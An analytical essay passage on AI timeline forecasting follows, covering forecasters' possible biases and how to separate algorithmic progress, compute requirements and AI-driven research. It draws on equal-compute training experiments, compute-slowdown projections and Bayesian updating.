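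Bio Anchors, published in 2020 with a median of 2050, fits Platt's Law exactly. Cotra's next forecast, in 2022, was 2040, whereas the law would have given 2052. Her weights on the anchors had little effect on the 2050 median, since equal weights gave nearly the same one. Nothing she wrote shows that she adjusted an input to get a plausible date. If she did, the slower rate of algorithmic progress is a better candidate than the weights, because she chose it by judgement and it has a large effect on the date.

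Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each parameter to the value he thought most accurate and got a median of about 2030. A critic objected that if the same model can give either 2030 or 2050, then the forecaster starts with an intuition and looks for parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse. He agreed that people in general fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuition still plays a central part in his own forecasts.

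His conduct since then supports him to some extent. In December 2025 he mostly adopted his group's later date for the automated coder rather than relying on his own intuition. A forecaster who only wanted a model that matched his intuition would have changed the parameters.

In August, Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have unintentionally chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the output of a simplified model before he set his values for how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three separate methods gave him almost the same date for the automated coder. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the person who chose the parameters for all three had not already held a view about the date.

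### Slow revision

When Cotra moved her median to 2040, she said she had an incentive to revise slowly. A forecaster might have this incentive because people who have relied on a published date want a reason when it changes, and because a forecaster who moves it ten years earlier and then five years back looks unreliable, even if both moves were correct given the evidence at the time.

A forecaster who revises too slowly produces a run of revisions in the same direction. If new evidence justifies moving a forecast from 2050 to 2030 and the forecaster covers half the remaining distance each year, the published dates will be 2040, 2035 and then 2032 or 2033, even if nothing new happens in the meantime. A forecaster who uses all the evidence at once can't know which way the next revision will go, because anything that pointed in one direction would already be part of the forecast.

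The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they do not follow this pattern. Cotra moved her dates earlier in a large revision in 2022, but one revision doesn't show a pattern. She also withdrew her 24-hour forecast within two months, which suggests that any reluctance to revise applies more to well-known dates than to small forecasts.

Pressure from colleagues may matter more than the forecaster's own earlier number. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence, other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, including some who usually expected AI sooner than she did. After Claude Opus 4.6 she again thought 10% was about right. Several people whose views she respected had also called her list of ten tasks somewhat too optimistic, but by August the list looked too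 cautious. In both cases, colleagues had pushed her towards a slower forecast shortly before the evidence pointed to faster progress.

### Which questions people ask and which forecasts they remember

The way researchers choose questions can make forecasters look biased when they aren't. Researchers usually create a new benchmark because existing systems do badly on it, so forecasters have only a few low scores to go on. Scores on MATH began at 7%, which left far more room for a forecast to be too low than too high, and forecasters who had watched the scores barely move had no reason to expect 50% within a year. If most of the questions are about new benchmarks, forecasters will therefore tend to underestimate progress on them, even if they judge progress in AI as a whole correctly.

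Predictions that something will happen by a given date, such as those in the *State of AI Report*, have the opposite effect, and a collection of them will make forecasters look too eager. Both kinds of prediction leave out long, loosely defined work, because nobody can settle questions such as whether AI has become a good manager. The scores are therefore most informative about the kind of ability in which AI has improved fastest.

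Selective memory also distorts the record. Steinhardt's MATH result became a standard example of how forecasters underestimate AI, and at least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited it as a warning. People rarely mention that AI did worse than predicted on altered images in Steinhardt's contest, and few remember that experts in 2016 expected AI to master Angry Birds by 2020. It's also easy to find somebody who predicted an event after it has happened. When 421 people answer the same survey, nearly every question will have a few who come close by luck alone, so a forecaster's record means little until it covers several years.

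## Choosing observations that separate the explanations

Forecasts of AI's abilities could have turned out too low for several reasons. The forecasters may have assumed too little growth in compute, overlooked a new training method or followed their usual habits. Any of these would produce low forecasts, so more examples of low forecasts can't show why the models' dates were late. Finding out requires observations that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

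The table shows what one should expect to see if each explanation accounted for the whole gap by itself.

| Explanation | Hindcast with measured inputs | Ability at fixed physical compute | Timing of any acceleration | Real-work output | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs grew faster than assumed | Closes the gap | Rises faster than assumed, if algorithms were the fast input | None needed | Rises with ability | Inputs too low |
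| Requirement set too high | Leaves a gap | Rises as assumed | None needed | AI does valuable work at less compute than the model implies | Inputs right, milestones early |
| Gains the model does not count | Leaves a gap | Jumps when a new method arrives | When the method arrives | Rises most on work that suits the method | Inputs right, abilities too low from then on |
| AI speeds up AI research | Leaves a gap, unless the model has feedback | Rises faster and faster | After AI takes over much of the research | Rises first inside AI companies | Increasingly too low |
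| Misleading impression of speed | Date stays late, and is right | Rises on benchmarks more than on other work | When popular tests pass through their steep phase | Lags far behind scores | Benchmarks too low, practical use too high |
| Forecasters' habits | Closes the gap, if habit lowered the inputs | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Same direction across years and subjects |

A hindcast can't distinguish fast input growth from forecasters' habits, because in both cases the assumed growth rates were too low. Both explanations can be true, since a habit may have led someone to choose a low growth rate. Only the forecasters' record on other questions can reveal the habit, and in the scored forecasts the direction of error changed over time.

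Fast algorithmic progress and uncounted gains both raise what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of training compute. Timing helps separate them, because ordinary algorithmic progress is gradual, while reasoning models arrived in 2024. Holding inference-time compute constant also helps, because part of the gain from reasoning models disappears when they have to answer briefly.

Rising benchmark scores with little change in ordinary work would fit either a misleading impression of rapid progress or AI-driven research. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could speed up its own development without transforming other jobs. It might become very good at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities improve slowly for lack of suitable data. Weak results in shops and offices therefore don't rule out AI speeding up its own development, and the better evidence for testing this is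 inside the AI companies.

Much of that evidence is unpublished. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on spending to run AI for research. As a cheap substitute for an experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little, a large supply of AI researchers might add little too.

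### Two explanations that give the same date

Fast algorithmic progress and a low compute requirement are especially hard to tell apart. The crossing formula, t = log10(R / C) / log10(g), gives the same date for both versions below. Each starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and uses the measured growth of physical compute.

| | Fast algorithms | Low requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of physical compute | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
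| Yearly gain from algorithms | 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 10.7-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Compute requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | 10^35 | 7 × 10^30 |
| Orders of magnitude to cover | 12 | 7.84 |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 1.03 | 0.672 |
| Years needed | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The fast-algorithms version keeps the Bio Anchors requirement and corrects the rate of algorithmic progress, while the low-requirement version keeps the slow rate and cuts the requirement by a factor of about 14,000. Both forecast the milestone around 2032, with a training run of about 3 × 10^29 physical FLOP. Even if that forecast proved exactly right, the date and the size of the run wouldn't show which version was correct.

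The versions do make different predictions about how quickly the compute needed to reproduce old results falls. If algorithms improve threefold a year, reproducing GPT-3 with methods five years newer takes about 240 times less compute, compared with only 3.7 times less if they improve 1.3-fold a year.

The two versions' predictions also differ if physical compute stops growing. If it stopped in 2028 and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the milestone would be delayed until about 2036 in the fast-algorithms version and about 2050 in the low-requirement version. This difference matters to a government considering a limit on compute, even though it can be ignored when forecasting the date under current trends.

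### Training old and new methods at equal compute

Released models are a poor basis for measuring algorithmic progress, because companies rarely publish their training compute and some have better methods than others. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, a year of progress would be a 240-million-fold improvement (5^12). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that scored higher with the same training compute, but had too few suitable models to test whether the gain depends on the size of the training run.

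Researchers can avoid these problems by training old and new methods themselves, with the same data and compute, but they need to do this at more than one scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares each new method with its predecessor at two levels of compute. If the gain is similar at both levels, the paper classes the advance as independent of compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The paper is also the source of the earlier finding that most gains came from innovations that save more compute in larger runs. The researchers compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements. All the models were small, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The researchers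 trained them on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

For each design they fitted a curve of the form

**removable error = k × C^(−α)**

where C is training compute and α determines how quickly more compute reduces the error. The last column follows from α.

| Design | α | Extra compute needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | About 31,000-fold |
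| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | About 2,400-fold |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | About 1,700-fold |

The refinements since 2017 barely changed α, so they save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed α a great deal, so its savings grew with scale. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

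Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 training runs of about 10^22 FLOP and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the better balance of data and parameters from the Chinchilla study a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains both depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

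If this is right, both versions in the earlier table misdescribe algorithmic progress, because they give it a growth rate of its own. The apparent rate also depends on which older design the new one is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with "mixture of experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. As training runs grow, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

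Forethought used an earlier version of these results to estimate progress at constant compute. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) along the historical path of growing training runs, but only about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) with runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from a single change, the switch to Transformers. Forethought also cites studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treated that gain as a constant factor of two, so progress may depend on scale more than they found.

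The extrapolation is the weak part. If the difference between the two values of α changed by up to 25% in either direction, with the measured result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI criticised the earlier version for extending its results by five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers.

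Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

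A rate of 1.57 is much closer to the 1.3 of the low-requirement version than to the usual estimate of 3. But Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains. Much research on model design makes very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and has little value in small runs. Careful data filtering, though, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and post-training. Their result is therefore consistent with either slow algorithmic progress or fast progress that appears only at large scale.

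Repeating both experiments at 10^22 FLOP would do much to settle this. One such run would cost about $25,000 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the value for 2025 in the earlier year-by-year calculation, but tuning the old methods fairly would take many runs. A reliable rate of algorithmic progress would also make the requirement easier to test, because researchers could calculate the effective compute of current systems and check whether those systems do as much work as a given requirement implies.

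### What a slowdown in compute would show

Even a perfect experiment on existing methods can't show what researchers would discover if compute stopped growing. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. They also offer a more hopeful interpretation of the same data, that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected larger runs, and might find other methods if compute were fixed.

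Compute, research staff and algorithms grew together for years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. A slowdown in compute alone would break this pattern. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects how METR's time horizon would change in that case.

They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

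**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

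Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rate of C and A. If companies also divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, which gives

**growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute**

The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

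Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, they had to infer Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks, and they did not consider the test decisive.

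The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the plain trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that horizon later, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by one year and one due in 2032 would slip by four.

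Later measurements weaken this forecast. The horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, and a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, is 3.4 doublings longer. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach it in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins, although the 80% horizon could still be late. The proportional rule is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. Even allowing for cheaper chips, research compute grew more slowly than large training runs had earlier, yet horizons were growing faster than before. The arrival of reasoning models could explain this exception, but the equation doesn't include it.

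The equation also leaves out AI's contribution as a researcher. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only singularity, meaning a self-sustaining loop of AI research. This assumption simplifies the derivation, but it means the forecast is not evidence against such a loop. The seven-year delay applies only as long as extra AI labour makes little difference. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation uses a 1.6-fold annual increase in OpenAI's staff, but a workforce of AI researchers could grow much faster.

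The opposite risk is that the flattening at the top of their test is real. Each further gain would then take more compute, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would grow from two years to seven.

The next table shows how a real slowdown could separate the explanations. It assumes that physical compute starts growing by half as many orders of magnitude a year, and that the horizon had been doubling every four months. The middle rows use the growth rates of the two versions that give 2032.

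| What drives progress | Fall in the rate of progress | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, including its effect on algorithms | 50% | 8 months |
| Compute and slow, independent algorithms | 41% | 6.8 months |
| Compute and fast, independent algorithms | 27% | 5.5 months |
| Self-sustaining AI research | Little or none | About 4 months or less |

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from about 18% below the estimate to 23% above it. With similar precision, a measured doubling time of eight months would rule out a true value of 5.5 months but not 6.8. A slowdown could therefore show whether algorithms depend heavily on compute, but it might not distinguish all four cases.

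The cause of the slowdown would also matter. If investors withdrew, companies would probably hire fewer researchers at the same time, and nobody could tell which loss had slowed progress. A shortage of chips or electricity would be more informative, because companies could keep hiring. Either way, the effect would take months to appear, since companies would first release models they had already trained.

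### Updating on one observation

Suppose a forecaster considers only the fast-algorithms and low-requirement versions, and starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of fast algorithms. The forecaster then learns of Patel and Han's result, in which efficiency at small scale improved by less than twofold a year. By Bayes' rule,

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if algorithms are fast / chance of the result if they are slow)**

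All the odds and percentages in this example are illustrative.

| Forecaster's view of small training runs | Chance of the result if fast | Chance if slow | New odds for fast | New probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They represent large runs well | 10% | 80% | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| They miss some of the gains | 40% | 80% | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| They miss most of the gains | 70% | 80% | 21 to 8 | 72% |

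The starting probability was 75%. The same result can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how much the forecaster trusts small runs. The top row is hard to defend because Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with scale.

These updates leave the forecast date at 2032, because both versions give that date, but they change what the forecaster should expect if compute stops growing in 2028. In the middle row, the probability that the milestone then slips to about 2050 rises from 25% to 40%.

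The calculation works only if the result has not already influenced the starting odds or the model. Whitfill and colleagues use the growth of METR's time horizon to estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. If a forecaster uses that value in a timeline model and the model then reproduces the horizon's growth up to 2025, the match does not confirm the model, because the value was derived from that growth. A fair test would fix the values first and compare the model's predictions with horizons measured from 2026 onwards.

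Another easy mistake is to count similar benchmarks, like the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, as separate evidence. Suppose scores on ten benchmarks are each twice as likely if algorithms are fast. Multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of 1,024 to 1, which is far too high if the scores tend to rise together. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, then n results carry about as much information as

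**n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten benchmarks count as about 1.2, and the odds should change by a factor of about 2.3. An eleventh benchmark would add almost nothing. A large equal-compute experiment would add much more, because its result doesn't depend on which model a company happened to release that year.
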